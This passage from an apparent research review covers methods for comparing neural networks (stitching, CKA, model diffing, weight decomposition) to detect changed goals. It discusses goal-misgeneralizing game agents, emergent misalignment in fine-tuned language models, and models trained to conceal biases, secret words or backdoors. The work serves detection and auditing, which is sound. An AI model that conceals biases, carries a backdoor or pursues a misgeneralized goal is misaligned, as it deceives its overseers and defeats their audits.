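The stitch from photographs to birdsong beat the baseline only at the last cut, and the noise failed at the first two cuts, so not every stitch works at every cut. Still, a network that recognises birds from their song and one that recognises objects in photographs have no cue in common, and they passed the test.

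Smith and colleagues also question whether a stitch shows which representation is better. The colour model's early layers improved the digit model, which would suggest that they are better than the digit model's own, but at some cuts the digit model's early layers also improved the colour model. Even stitching the digit model to itself raised its accuracy, so the map itself must be able to improve accuracy.

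Many of these experiments depart from the usual procedure because the map is trained on a task that the end model was never trained on. Smith and colleagues did this deliberately, to exclude any leak of information. The first experiment follows the usual procedure, and it alone shows that two networks can pass a stitching test even when they use different cues to solve the same task.

### Why the map succeeds

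Smith and colleagues favour the explanation that the front models group their inputs into well-separated clusters, one for each class. The map then only has to send each cluster to a place where the end model gives the right answer, regardless of what the front model used to form the clusters. They support this by showing that the stitched network's accuracy fell when they increased the noise around the ten random vectors until the clusters began to overlap.

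Stitching is easy because an affine map on a d-dimensional space can send any d + 1 affinely independent points to any targets. Ten clusters therefore need only nine dimensions, and the last hidden layer of ResNet-18, the network in the digit experiments, has 512. The coin game has three training inputs and two hidden units, so any front model whose three hidden vectors don't lie on one line will join to A perfectly, even if the vectors are random.

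This also explains why the control with an untrained network was reassuring for the wrong reason. An untrained network doesn't sort images into classes, so the map has no clusters to move. The control didn't include a network trained on the wrong cue, which does sort images into classes.

A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because training may just not have found the right map. Csiszárik and colleagues trained maps from 50 random starting points and found that some got stuck at poor solutions, although good ones existed.

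### Stitching in both directions

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) argue in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that one successful stitch cannot establish that two representations are the same. A successful stitch shows that the front model's layer contains all the information about the answer that the end model's layer contains, but the front model's layer may contain more. For example, an early layer of a network can always be stitched to the next one, because the network's own weights map one to the other, but stitching in the reverse direction can fail because the later layer may have discarded information.

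They therefore call two layers Z₁ and Z₂ functionally similar for a task Y only if

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0.

The first term is the information Z₂ adds about the correct answer once Z₁ is known, and the second swaps Z₁ and Z₂. With unlimited maps and end models that make the best possible use of their activations, this holds exactly when perfect stitches exist both ways. In practice the maps are limited, so Almudévar and Ortega count only usable information, the part that a chosen family of maps can extract. To compute their practical score, they divide the stitched network's accuracy by the end model's in each direction and take the lower result.

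One study compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. Many pairs scored about equally when stitched in either direction, but for many others one direction worked far better, so testing only one direction would have been misleading.

Whether two networks count as the same also depends on which maps are allowed. Almudévar and Ortega study a related score, the share of one layer's variance that a map can reconstruct from the other layer, and prove that allowing more maps can raise it but never lower it. In their experiments, affine maps scored at least as high as rotations with rescaling for every pair, and rotations with rescaling scored at least as high as rotations alone. Choosing the maps is thus the same kind of decision as choosing which transformations an index should ignore. The added risk is that a map from a large family can compute things that neither network computes.

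Functional similarity also depends on the task. Two layers that are similar for a detailed task are also similar for any coarser version of it, but the reverse need not hold. On CIFAR-100, layers scored higher when the task was to name one of 20 broad groups rather than one of 100 classes. For the coin game, this is a reason to check a stitch against exact move scores, since two networks can rank the same move best and still score the others differently.

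None of this separates A from C on the training inputs, where c equals e, so each hidden layer fully determines the correct score and both information terms are zero. The two-way requirement would reject the pair of ordinary and stylised ImageNet networks, because stitching in the weaker direction reached only 65% of its baseline. But Smith and colleagues attribute that failure to the stylised network's lower accuracy on its own task. For the digit and colour models, both directions succeeded at some cuts. Almudévar and Ortega tested only image classifiers, and only pairs of the same broad type.

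### Matching activations directly

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, blame the training objective. They ran two tests on networks trained on CIFAR-10. In the first, they stitched each layer of a network to every layer of the same network and checked whether it scored highest when stitched to itself. In the second, they stitched two networks trained from different starting points and checked whether each layer scored highest with its counterpart. The table shows how often each method picked the right layer for ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer.

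| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching with true labels | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitching with direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

When the stitching map was trained on true labels, stitching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal activations from those produced by unfamiliar images. The detectors flagged most of the activations from label-trained maps as abnormal, even though the stitched network's accuracy stayed high. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself and started with a map that changed nothing. In those cases, training had moved the map away from a perfect solution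 to one that suited the labels slightly better.

Direct matching did better, in that when it gave high accuracy, the detectors also classified the activations as normal. Balogh and Jelasity then ran the kind of test that Ding and colleagues had used for similarity indices. The rank correlations between direct matching and accuracy ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 across three datasets, and no other method was as consistent.

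There is also a theoretical reason to trust a good direct match. Let δ be the average squared difference between the mapped activations and the end model's own, and suppose the later layers magnify any change in their input at most κ times. Insulla and colleagues prove a bound that one can rewrite as

√(error of stitched network) ≤ √(error of end model) + κ√δ,

where the errors are average squared errors. A small δ therefore guarantees a good stitch. The converse fails, since a stitch can work well without matching the activations, as the clustered noise did.

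δ is an average, so it depends on the inputs. For A and C it is zero on the training data, so the bound holds, but a checker would learn nothing about c = 2, e = 0. Balogh and Jelasity compared networks that differed in their starting points, not in the cues they relied on. When Athanasiadis and colleagues tested direct matching on networks that relied on different cues, it also gave high similarity in the deeper layers.

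### Inputs that the front model cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis and colleagues change the inputs on which the map is fitted. They start from the observation that a network ignores some differences between inputs, and that a network with another strategy ignores different ones. Their procedure, invariance-aware stitching, has three steps:

1. For each training image x, start from random noise and adjust it until the front model's activations at the cut are almost the same as for x. Call the result x′.
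2. Fit the map on the new images, using the end model's response to x′ as the target.
3. Test the stitched network on ordinary images, by how closely its predictions agree with the end model's.

If the front model relies on the colour of one pixel, x′ needs to reproduce only the effect of that pixel and may contain no recognisable object. An end model that detects objects then responds to x′ more or less arbitrarily, so the map has no consistent relationship to learn. The method requires a target from the end model, so it works with direct matching or the end model's outputs but not with true labels.

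In the main experiment, the end model was an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, and each of the four front models differed from it more than the last. The first was the end model itself, the second was a copy trained from another starting point, and the third had learned its features without labels. The fourth had learned from photographs in which a coloured pixel revealed the class, and it was barely better than chance on photographs without the pixel. Ordinary stitching gave all four high scores in the deeper layers, under every objective. With the new procedure, agreement fell faster the more the front model differed, and for the pixel model it quickly dropped to chance.

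To test whether the noise-like images were simply too poor to train on, Athanasiadis and colleagues also fitted maps on them with true labels, without using the end model's response to x′. These maps worked about as well as maps fitted on ordinary photographs, so the images still contained what the front model needed.

The procedure also made the map less likely to learn cues that the two networks had not. When telltale pixels that neither network had seen before were added to the images, ordinary stitches learned to use them, but invariance-aware stitches mostly did not. A third experiment revisited an earlier finding that adversarially trained networks are interchangeable with ordinary ones. The new procedure revealed differences between the two kinds, and the adversarially trained networks were most similar to one another.

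Invariance-aware stitching gets all three pairs right in the coin game. Network A represents two moves with the same c identically, whatever their e. Suppose the search for x′ keeps c and picks e from 0, 1 and 2 at random. With C as the end model, the target output is then 0, 1 or 3 with equal probability for every value of c, so the best map always outputs the average, 4/3. C outputs 0, 1 and 3 on the original training inputs, so the stitch fails without anyone having to choose a distinguishing input by hand. With B or D as the end model, the targets depend only on c, and the stitch succeeds as before.

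When two networks compute the same function, fitting the map to the end model's outputs on these inputs does not itself cause a false alarm. If the front model's activations are the same for x and x′, so is its output. The end model's output equals the front model's on every input, so it is also the same for x and x′, and the map has the same targets as it would with x.

The search must be free to leave the training distribution, because if it only tried inputs with c = e it would find nothing new. Even two ordinary networks that differ only in their starting points lose some agreement, since each ignores somewhat different things. Their functions do differ on strange images, but this may not matter for what either network is for, and the paper gives no threshold for when to worry. None of the objectives worked best on every architecture, and all the experiments used image classifiers.

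A more basic problem arises when both networks represent both cues. Two networks could have the same four hidden units, A's pair and C's pair, with one network's readout using only the first pair and the other's using only the second. One agent would pursue the coin and the other the end of the level. Because their hidden layers are identical, stitching them with the identity map reproduces the end model on every input, in both directions. Invariance-aware stitching doesn't help, because the two hidden layers have the same invariances. Capable agents are probably more like these networks than like A or C, since an agent navigating a level has reason to track both the coin and the exit, whichever it is pursuing.

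## Agents and language models known to have different goals

Classifiers that rely on different cues are only an analogy for agents with different goals. A comparison method can be tested more directly on networks that behave alike in training but pursue different goals elsewhere. Researchers have trained many such agents to play simple video games. More recently, they have produced language models that become harmful after a small amount of extra training, and have looked for what changed inside them.

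### Game agents with different goals

Langosco and colleagues trained several agents besides the one that ignored the coin. They trained one to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They trained another to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. A third needed keys to open chests and got a reward only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though it didn't need the extra keys.

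The coin agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward to guide the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value a location. The critic is the component most like networks A to D, so comparing two agents' critics could give the wrong answer about the goals behind their moves.

All these agents differ from what their designers intended, but a comparison method also needs agents that differ from one another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, obtained them by changing only the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and selects its training levels. They trained more than 1,000 agents, using smaller mazes that cut the processor time for each run from 40 hours to about 40 minutes.

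The first hundred agents learned to reach a yellow line. Each then played 1,000 new levels that contained two other objects. Trained agents took 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, so a long episode suggested that an agent had lost competence. An agent on its way to one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek counted a choice rate of 80% as a full preference.

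Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem when offered a choice between it and a red line, and several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many preferred the line and others preferred the gem. Most of the agents stayed competent in both tests.

The simpler and likelier explanation is that the agents rely on different parts of their input, not that some learned a colour and others a shape. The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green, so in the green grid a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training, and an agent that relies on that grid goes to it. The green line does not appear in the red grid, but the gem does, so an agent that relies on the red grid goes to the gem.

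To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another hundred agents on a black background and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two. How strongly an agent preferred green to red accounted for 56% of the variation in its choices between the yellow gem and the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may also have learned something about shape.

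Two agents that rely on different grids are closely analogous to networks A and C. Every pixel of a yellow line has the same value in the red and green grids, just as c equals e throughout training in the coin game. The reward is therefore the same whichever grid an agent relies on, and which one it relies on depends on the seed.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found rarer differences among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while staying highly competent. Another did worse than random whenever both objects were lines of a single primary colour. If one seed in 512 produces an unusual goal, a developer who retrains a system ten times has about a 2% chance of seeing it.

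Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured their agents' behaviour and did not compare their internals, but the agents would make a good test for weight matching, similarity indices and stitching. The hundred agents form 4,950 pairs. Pairs that share a strong preference would show how often a method wrongly finds a difference, and pairs with opposite preferences would show how often it misses one. Because all the agents had the same design, reward and training procedure, the test would avoid the main weakness of the shortcut tests in ReSi, where the groups of models had different training data. The test would be easy if the probe inputs included red and green lines, and much harder if they included only the yellow lines from training.

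### A network with several copies of a goal

Networks that represent two possible goals and act on one of them are especially hard to compare, and one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents is such a network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied this agent, which has 3.5 million weights, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During training, it had always found the cheese within the top right 5 × 5 squares. They ran it in about 5,000 new mazes where the path to the cheese and the path to the top right corner diverge.

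The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes and often headed for the corner in the others. A simple statistical model that used three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps. Seeing cheese nearby apparently draws the agent towards it, even if the route is long.

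They then looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that serves as a rough map of the maze. They inspected these channels by eye and found 11 with high activations at the cheese's location.

To check that these channels affect the agent's choices, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, this should change the agent's choices only when the other maze has its cheese in a different place. Over 200 mazes, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the location differed and in 11% when it was the same. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, but given the 11%, they seem to carry something else too.

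Editing the channels could also redirect the agent. When Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to a large positive value, the agent often walked to the corresponding place in the maze. They measured the effect as the typical probability of each correct move along the direct path to a target, averaged over all possible targets in mazes of 13 × 13 squares. It was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Moving the cheese itself to the target worked better still, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find. Rajcic and Søgaard's point that one system may contain several mechanisms for the same goal seems to hold here.

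The ten additional channels are not necessarily spare copies just because they added so little. Suppose we split each of network A's hidden units into two copies, each with half the readout. Deleting either full set of copies halves every score, so the agent makes the same moves as before. Deleting both sets makes every score zero and leaves the agent with no goal. An experimenter who deleted only one set at a time would wrongly conclude that both were spare. By contrast, deleting the third unit of D makes no difference, whatever else is deleted. To distinguish the two cases, an experimenter has to test deletions in combination, and 11 channels have 2,047 combinations.

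A copy can also be active in one situation and inactive in another. When Mini and colleagues inserted activations from another maze, the agent went to where the cheese was in that maze if the location was near the top right corner, but ignored the location if it was far from the corner.

An edit's effect can also depend on whether it adds or subtracts a vector. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector during a run made the agent much less likely to seek cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent there when added but had no effect when subtracted. Someone who only added the cheese vector, or only subtracted the corner vector, could wrongly conclude that the representation had no influence.

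Two maze agents could therefore share these 11 channels and still have different goals. For example, one might leave its path to reach distant cheese, while the other might do so only for nearby cheese.

### Do misaligned language models share a direction?

Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Jan Betley and colleagues, who discovered the effect, found that it largely disappeared when they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

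Different harmful datasets produce similar behaviour, so researchers have asked whether they also produce the same change inside the model. They usually average a model's activations over misaligned answers, do the same for aligned answers, and subtract. The difference is a direction in the residual stream. The cosine between two models' directions is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

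Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different datasets have very similar directions, with cosines mostly above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, August 2026) challenged the generality of this finding by extending the comparison to models trained on code and on unusual aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The table gives the average cosine across layers.

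| Original model | Training data of the two fine-tuned versions | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice; financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice; insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice; insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice; aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice; the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice; aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

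Another experiment tested whether removing a direction from the activations would reduce misalignment. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. It isn't clear why removing a direction almost perpendicular to the model's own should have such a large effect. Removing random directions would help to show whether the effect is specific to the insecure-code direction.

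The results are evidence against a single direction shared by every misaligned model, but they do not show that the models have different goals. The direction depends on the format of the training data as well as its content, since rewriting the medical advice as code lowered the cosine to 0.46. A shared format may therefore partly explain the high cosines between models trained on advice, and a different format may explain their low cosines with the code-trained models even if all the models favour the same things.

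In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026), Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared components instead of shared directions. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. For each of 368 attention heads, they copied the fine-tuned head's output into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations towards the misaligned direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three models. If each top five were chosen at random, the expected number of heads common to all three would be less than 0.001.

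Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model and judged the resulting answers. As a control, they replaced random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
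| Extreme-sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly contribute to the behaviour, though the medical model kept more than half of its misaligned answers. The three shared heads were also interchangeable to some extent. Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model into another, which reproduced between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on the model's preference for fixed misaligned answers. The experiment used only nine questions. It also doesn't address Li and colleagues' objection about code, because every training set consisted of advice.

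*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026) argues that the fine-tuned models resemble one another because they all use a structure already in the original model. To find this structure, Nadaf gave an ordinary Qwen model the same answer to read twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the words of the answer were identical, any difference in activations over them came from the description.

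Nadaf did this for four topics, including code, and kept the four main directions of difference for each. The four-dimensional subspaces for different topics had an average overlap of 0.51, on a scale where 1 means identical and random subspaces score about 0.0008. Nadaf then tested whether the shared subspace causes misalignment:

- Removing it from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%.
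- Adding it to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.
- Removing it only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, eliminated about a third of the misalignment.

The first result is harder to interpret than it looks, because the model also failed to learn the narrow harmful behaviour in its training data. The intervention may have stopped the model from representing a bad adviser of any kind. The last result resembles the one from the maze network, where editing the known channels did not fully control the agent's behaviour.

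Nadaf's subspace is compatible with Li and colleagues' low cosines, because a four-dimensional subspace has room for four mutually perpendicular directions. Two fine-tuned models could therefore both use it and still have a cosine of zero. Nobody has shown that the code-trained models do this. Nadaf measured how closely the changes in three published fine-tuned models matched in direction and obtained 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes, but these models were again trained on medical, financial and sports advice.

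Li and colleagues also dispute that emergent misalignment amounts to adopting an evil persona. They found that a fine-tuned model gives more harmful answers to questions that the original model represents as similar to the training data. In four models trained on insecure code, the average correlation between distance from that data and harmfulness was −0.75. When the researchers instead instructed the original models to be evil, the average was −0.08. Nadaf's experiments show that persona directions can cause misalignment, but if a model has adopted a general persona, the harmfulness of its answers should not depend so heavily on how close a question is to its training data.

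All these comparisons rely on the models having a common ancestor. Two fine-tuned versions of one checkpoint start from the same weights, so their attention heads are in the same order and their residual stream coordinates have the same meaning. Re-encoding one version without changing its behavior would remove these correspondences. In a stream of 5,120 dimensions, a random rotation would typically reduce a cosine of 0.9 to around 0.01, and reordering the heads would destroy the match that Haseeb and Tahir found.

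Separately pretrained models do not share coordinates, so unless a researcher first aligns their representations, a low cosine similarity between them can wrongly suggest that the models have different values.

### Comparing a model with its own earlier version

A common ancestor also allows a more direct approach called model diffing, which compares a model with its fine-tuned version to find out what the fine-tuning changed. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) contrasts model diffing with similarity indices, which usually measure how alike two representations are without identifying the features that training introduced or strengthened.

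The simplest comparison runs both models on the same text and subtracts one set of activations from the other. As the four small networks showed, this flags a re-encoding like B as a difference and misses a changed goal like C's. Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes and leaves the units in place, as Juneja and colleagues found for copies of BERT, so it is unlikely to cause the first error, but the comparison could still miss a changed goal.

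Other methods break the activations down into features, which are directions that ideally each represent one concept. A sparse autoencoder learns a list of these features from one model's activations, and a crosscoder learns a shared list for two models, even if they differ in design. A feature that appears only after fine-tuning may reveal what the model has learned. But Barez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents an old feature, and that these methods cannot yet distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. Re-encoding can therefore cause the same false alarm here as elsewhere, even when one model was fine-tuned from the other.

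Three recent methods do not use a list of features. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) averaged the difference in activations between the original and fine-tuned models over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts. They interpreted this average by inserting it into a prompt that made the model express it as words, and by adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions, which exaggerated the effects of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the first technique produced words such as "culinary", and the second led the model to answer a request for a joke with a cake recipe.

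Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning for 33 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. The agent, which could also ask the original and fine-tuned models five questions, identified the broad purpose for 91% of them. An agent without the activation differences did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. The success rates for identifying more specific details were 30% with the activation differences and 1% without them.

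Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use only the models' outputs. Their method has three steps:

1. Run both models on about 1,000 pieces of ordinary text.
2. At each of the first 30 positions, find the 100 tokens whose logits the fine-tuning has raised the most.
3. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and keep the most frequent.

Re-encoding cannot cause a false alarm here, because it doesn't change the outputs. Even the softmax symmetry, which adds the same amount to every logit, doesn't change which tokens rise the most. The method could still miss the difference between A and C if the reference text, which supplies the probe inputs, never distinguishes the two goals.

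Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a Llama model with 52 hidden biases. The model had false beliefs about what reward models prefer (for example, that they favour recipes with chocolate) and had been trained further to conceal them. Without any targeted questions, the method found tokens related to at least a third of the biases, such as "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". The results depended on the reference text. For a bias about colour words in Spanish answers, colour words appeared among the top tokens only when that text was Spanish or multilingual.

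The count of a third may overstate how much an auditor would learn. Kocher and colleagues could match the tokens against a list of the biases. An auditor without the list would see "aluminum", "atomic" and "iron", and would have to guess that the model was biased toward quoting atomic numbers whenever an answer mentions a chemical element.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (October 2026) tried to describe in full sentences how a fine-tuned model's activations differ from the original's. One part of a natural language autoencoder writes a description of an activation vector, and the other reconstructs the vector from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The researchers gave the first part the difference between the two models' activations.

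This worked fairly well for models that had learned to conceal a secret word. At least one description contained the word for most of these models. The clearest signals often came from fixed tokens before the user's prompt, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to answer anything. Results were weaker for emergent misalignment. The table shows how well an auditing agent described the fine-tuning of three models, on a scale from 1 to 5. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

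| Harmful training data | Minder and colleagues' method | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Five questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme-sports advice | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The autoencoder was trained on the original model's activations, so it could work on a fine-tuned version only if the two models still represented things in much the same way. This was mostly true for lightly fine-tuned models. But for a version of Qwen with a large amount of additional training on code, the autoencoder's reconstructions were too poor to use. A developer therefore cannot assume that two models are directly comparable just because one was fine-tuned from the other.

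### Changed values or traces of the training data

A model can carry signs of its training data without having adopted a new goal, and much of what these methods find may be such signs. In Minder and colleagues' grading scheme, an agent could earn a 2 on a misaligned model by recognising that the model's training data concerned medicine, without noticing that the advice was bad. Their 91% success rate counts every grade of 2 or more. When the agent had only the activation differences and could not ask questions, it reliably noticed harmful data or abnormal behaviour in three of the six misaligned models.

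Blasi Núñez and colleagues saw the same pattern in their descriptions, which typically began with the style of the text, such as a blog article, and mentioned the financial or medical topic only in passing. The auditing agent rarely included the misaligned behaviour in its conclusion. With Diff Mining, the token "chocolate" shows that chocolate has become more prominent, but not whether the model recommends it, warns against it or believes that someone else likes it. Similarly, an agent that seeks the coin and one that avoids it would both have "coin" among their most prominent concepts.

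Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. All the examples in a narrow dataset share a theme, so a model can reduce its loss by representing that theme all the time, even when processing unrelated text. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's along the direction of the average difference. Predictions of the fine-tuning data became worse in all three models they tested. Predictions of unrelated text improved in two of them, as one would expect if the traces were overfitting.

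The traces also faded when Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Once there was as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2. The false facts also weakened in a small Llama model, but in small Qwen and Gemma models they persisted much better than the traces did. A model can therefore keep most of what it learned after the evidence in its activation differences has largely disappeared. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace, although it changes behaviour a great deal. Kocher and colleagues' method worked better than activation differences on mixed data at every proportion they tried, even with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data.

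Minder and colleagues included a model that had learned to love cats from training only on lists of numbers. Its activation differences produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the auditing agent correctly identified the preference without asking any questions. The dataset never mentioned cats, so this result is hard to dismiss as a trace of the training topic, and the method must have detected something the model had acquired. This was only one model, with a simple and obvious preference, but it suggests that activation differences can reveal a changed value when that value affects the model's activations even on unrelated text.

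A better test would compare models trained on the same content with different intentions, but Nadaf's results suggest this would be difficult. Nadaf measured how the first step of training on insecure code shifts the original model's preference towards misaligned answers, and compared this with the effect of a step on the same code presented as educational. Across 75 groups of questions, the two effects had a correlation of 0.99. The extra shift from the insecure version was only about 7% as large as the shift they shared, so a method that looks for the largest change would mostly find the shared shift.

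After 375 steps, the two kinds of model did not differ in their answers as expected either. Those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%, so this pair is unsuitable for testing whether a method detects changed values. Models trained on medical advice may be more promising. Haseeb and Tahir trained one on harmless medical advice as a control, and none of its 112 answers in a pilot were misaligned. A diffing method that reported "medical advice" for both this model and the harmful one would have detected only their shared topic.

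## Inputs and interventions that separate the two cases

Activation-based comparisons miss the difference between networks A and C when the two goals agree on every probe input. One remedy is to add inputs on which the goals disagree, and another is to change the networks' activations directly and observe the effect on their outputs.

### CKA with distinguishing inputs

Suppose the probe inputs are the three training inputs plus c = 2, e = 0 and c = 0, e = 2. The centred activations of A's units are now (−1, 0, 1, 1, −1) and (−0.4, −0.4, 0.6, 0.6, −0.4). Those of C's units are (−1, 0, 1, −1, 1) and (−0.4, −0.4, 0.6, −0.4, 0.6). Of the four dot products between A's columns and C's, three are zero and one is 0.2, so the numerator of CKA is 0.04. The denominator is 25.44, so the CKA is about 0.002.

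The last column of the table uses a larger probe set, with 100 copies of each training input and one copy of each new input.

| Pair | Training inputs only | Two new inputs added | 300 training inputs and two new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.99 |
| A and D | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.002 | 0.96 |

The comparison detects the changed goal when two of the five inputs are new, but when only two of 302 are new, it misses the change and C again scores far above D. A researcher who draws probes from realistic data could therefore include a few distinguishing inputs and still overlook the changed goal.

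The false alarm on D also remains. With the five inputs, a threshold of 0.5 classifies all three pairs correctly only because D's useless unit responds to c. If that unit were 10 · ReLU(e), still with a readout of zero, the network would compute exactly the same function as A, but its CKA with A would be 0.01, almost as low as for C.

### Why not just compare outputs?

Running A and C on the input c = 2, e = 0 shows that they differ without using CKA, since A outputs 3 and C outputs 0. Comparing outputs also doesn't wrongly flag B or D as different from A. For inputs we already have, this objection to comparing activations seems right, and the activations can at most help explain the difference.

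A single run may not be enough to tell the two cases apart. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), researchers altered models so that a secret phrase in the prompt would make them bring up a particular topic. The models often failed to react to the phrase, so asking one question with it revealed the topic only some of the time. Asking 20 questions worked better.

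Internals are more useful before anyone knows which input reveals the difference. Activation-based methods help only partly, because someone still has to choose the probe inputs. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2023) lists the data as one of five choices that researchers make in any such comparison. Activations on ordinary inputs sometimes hint at differences that don't show in the outputs, as they did for the BERT classifiers tested on HANS. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) proposes using crosscoders to find "unknown unknowns" in new models, as a first step before other tests. But a crosscoder trained on the coin game's training inputs would find no difference between A and C.

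### Using the weights to find an input

Comparing weights avoids this limitation. The incoming weights of A and C differ only along e − c, so inputs on which c and e differ are worth trying. Running both networks on one of these inputs then confirms that the difference matters.

For larger weight matrices, a singular value decomposition serves the same purpose. It breaks the difference between two matrices into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by strength. The difference between A and C, where the goal changed, has one pair, with strength 2 and an input direction along which c falls as e rises. With an empty unit added to A, the difference between A and D, where the change is harmless, also has one pair, but its strength is 10.

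Weight comparison can also detect differences that never affect a network's output in the game. If someone adds a unit ReLU(c − 1,000) with a nonzero readout to A, the exact test for networks with one hidden layer will correctly report a different function. But the unit always outputs zero in the game, because no move brings the agent 1,000 steps nearer to the coin.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, apply this decomposition to the difference between a fine-tuned language model's weights and the original model's. They argue that the strongest directions encode the behaviours that fine-tuning added. They then monitor the model in use by measuring how closely its activations line up with those directions, which means they can flag a behaviour only once it occurs.

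*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) instead converts the output directions into tokens. This requires no inputs, so it could in principle expose a backdoor before anyone triggers it. The conversion works only for matrices that write to the residual stream, because matrices that read from it produce values for hidden units, which have no direct translation into tokens.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* trains an adapter to describe the hidden topic that a weight difference encodes. After training on the simplest kind of weight change, the adapter also accurately described more complex ones, including changes to all of a model's weights. This is encouraging, but the researchers had planted a single topic in each model. GPT-6 Astra did no better than chance at identifying backdoored adapters from their weights. Like the other comparisons of fine-tuned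 models, these methods all rely on the models having a common ancestor.

### Searching for disagreement

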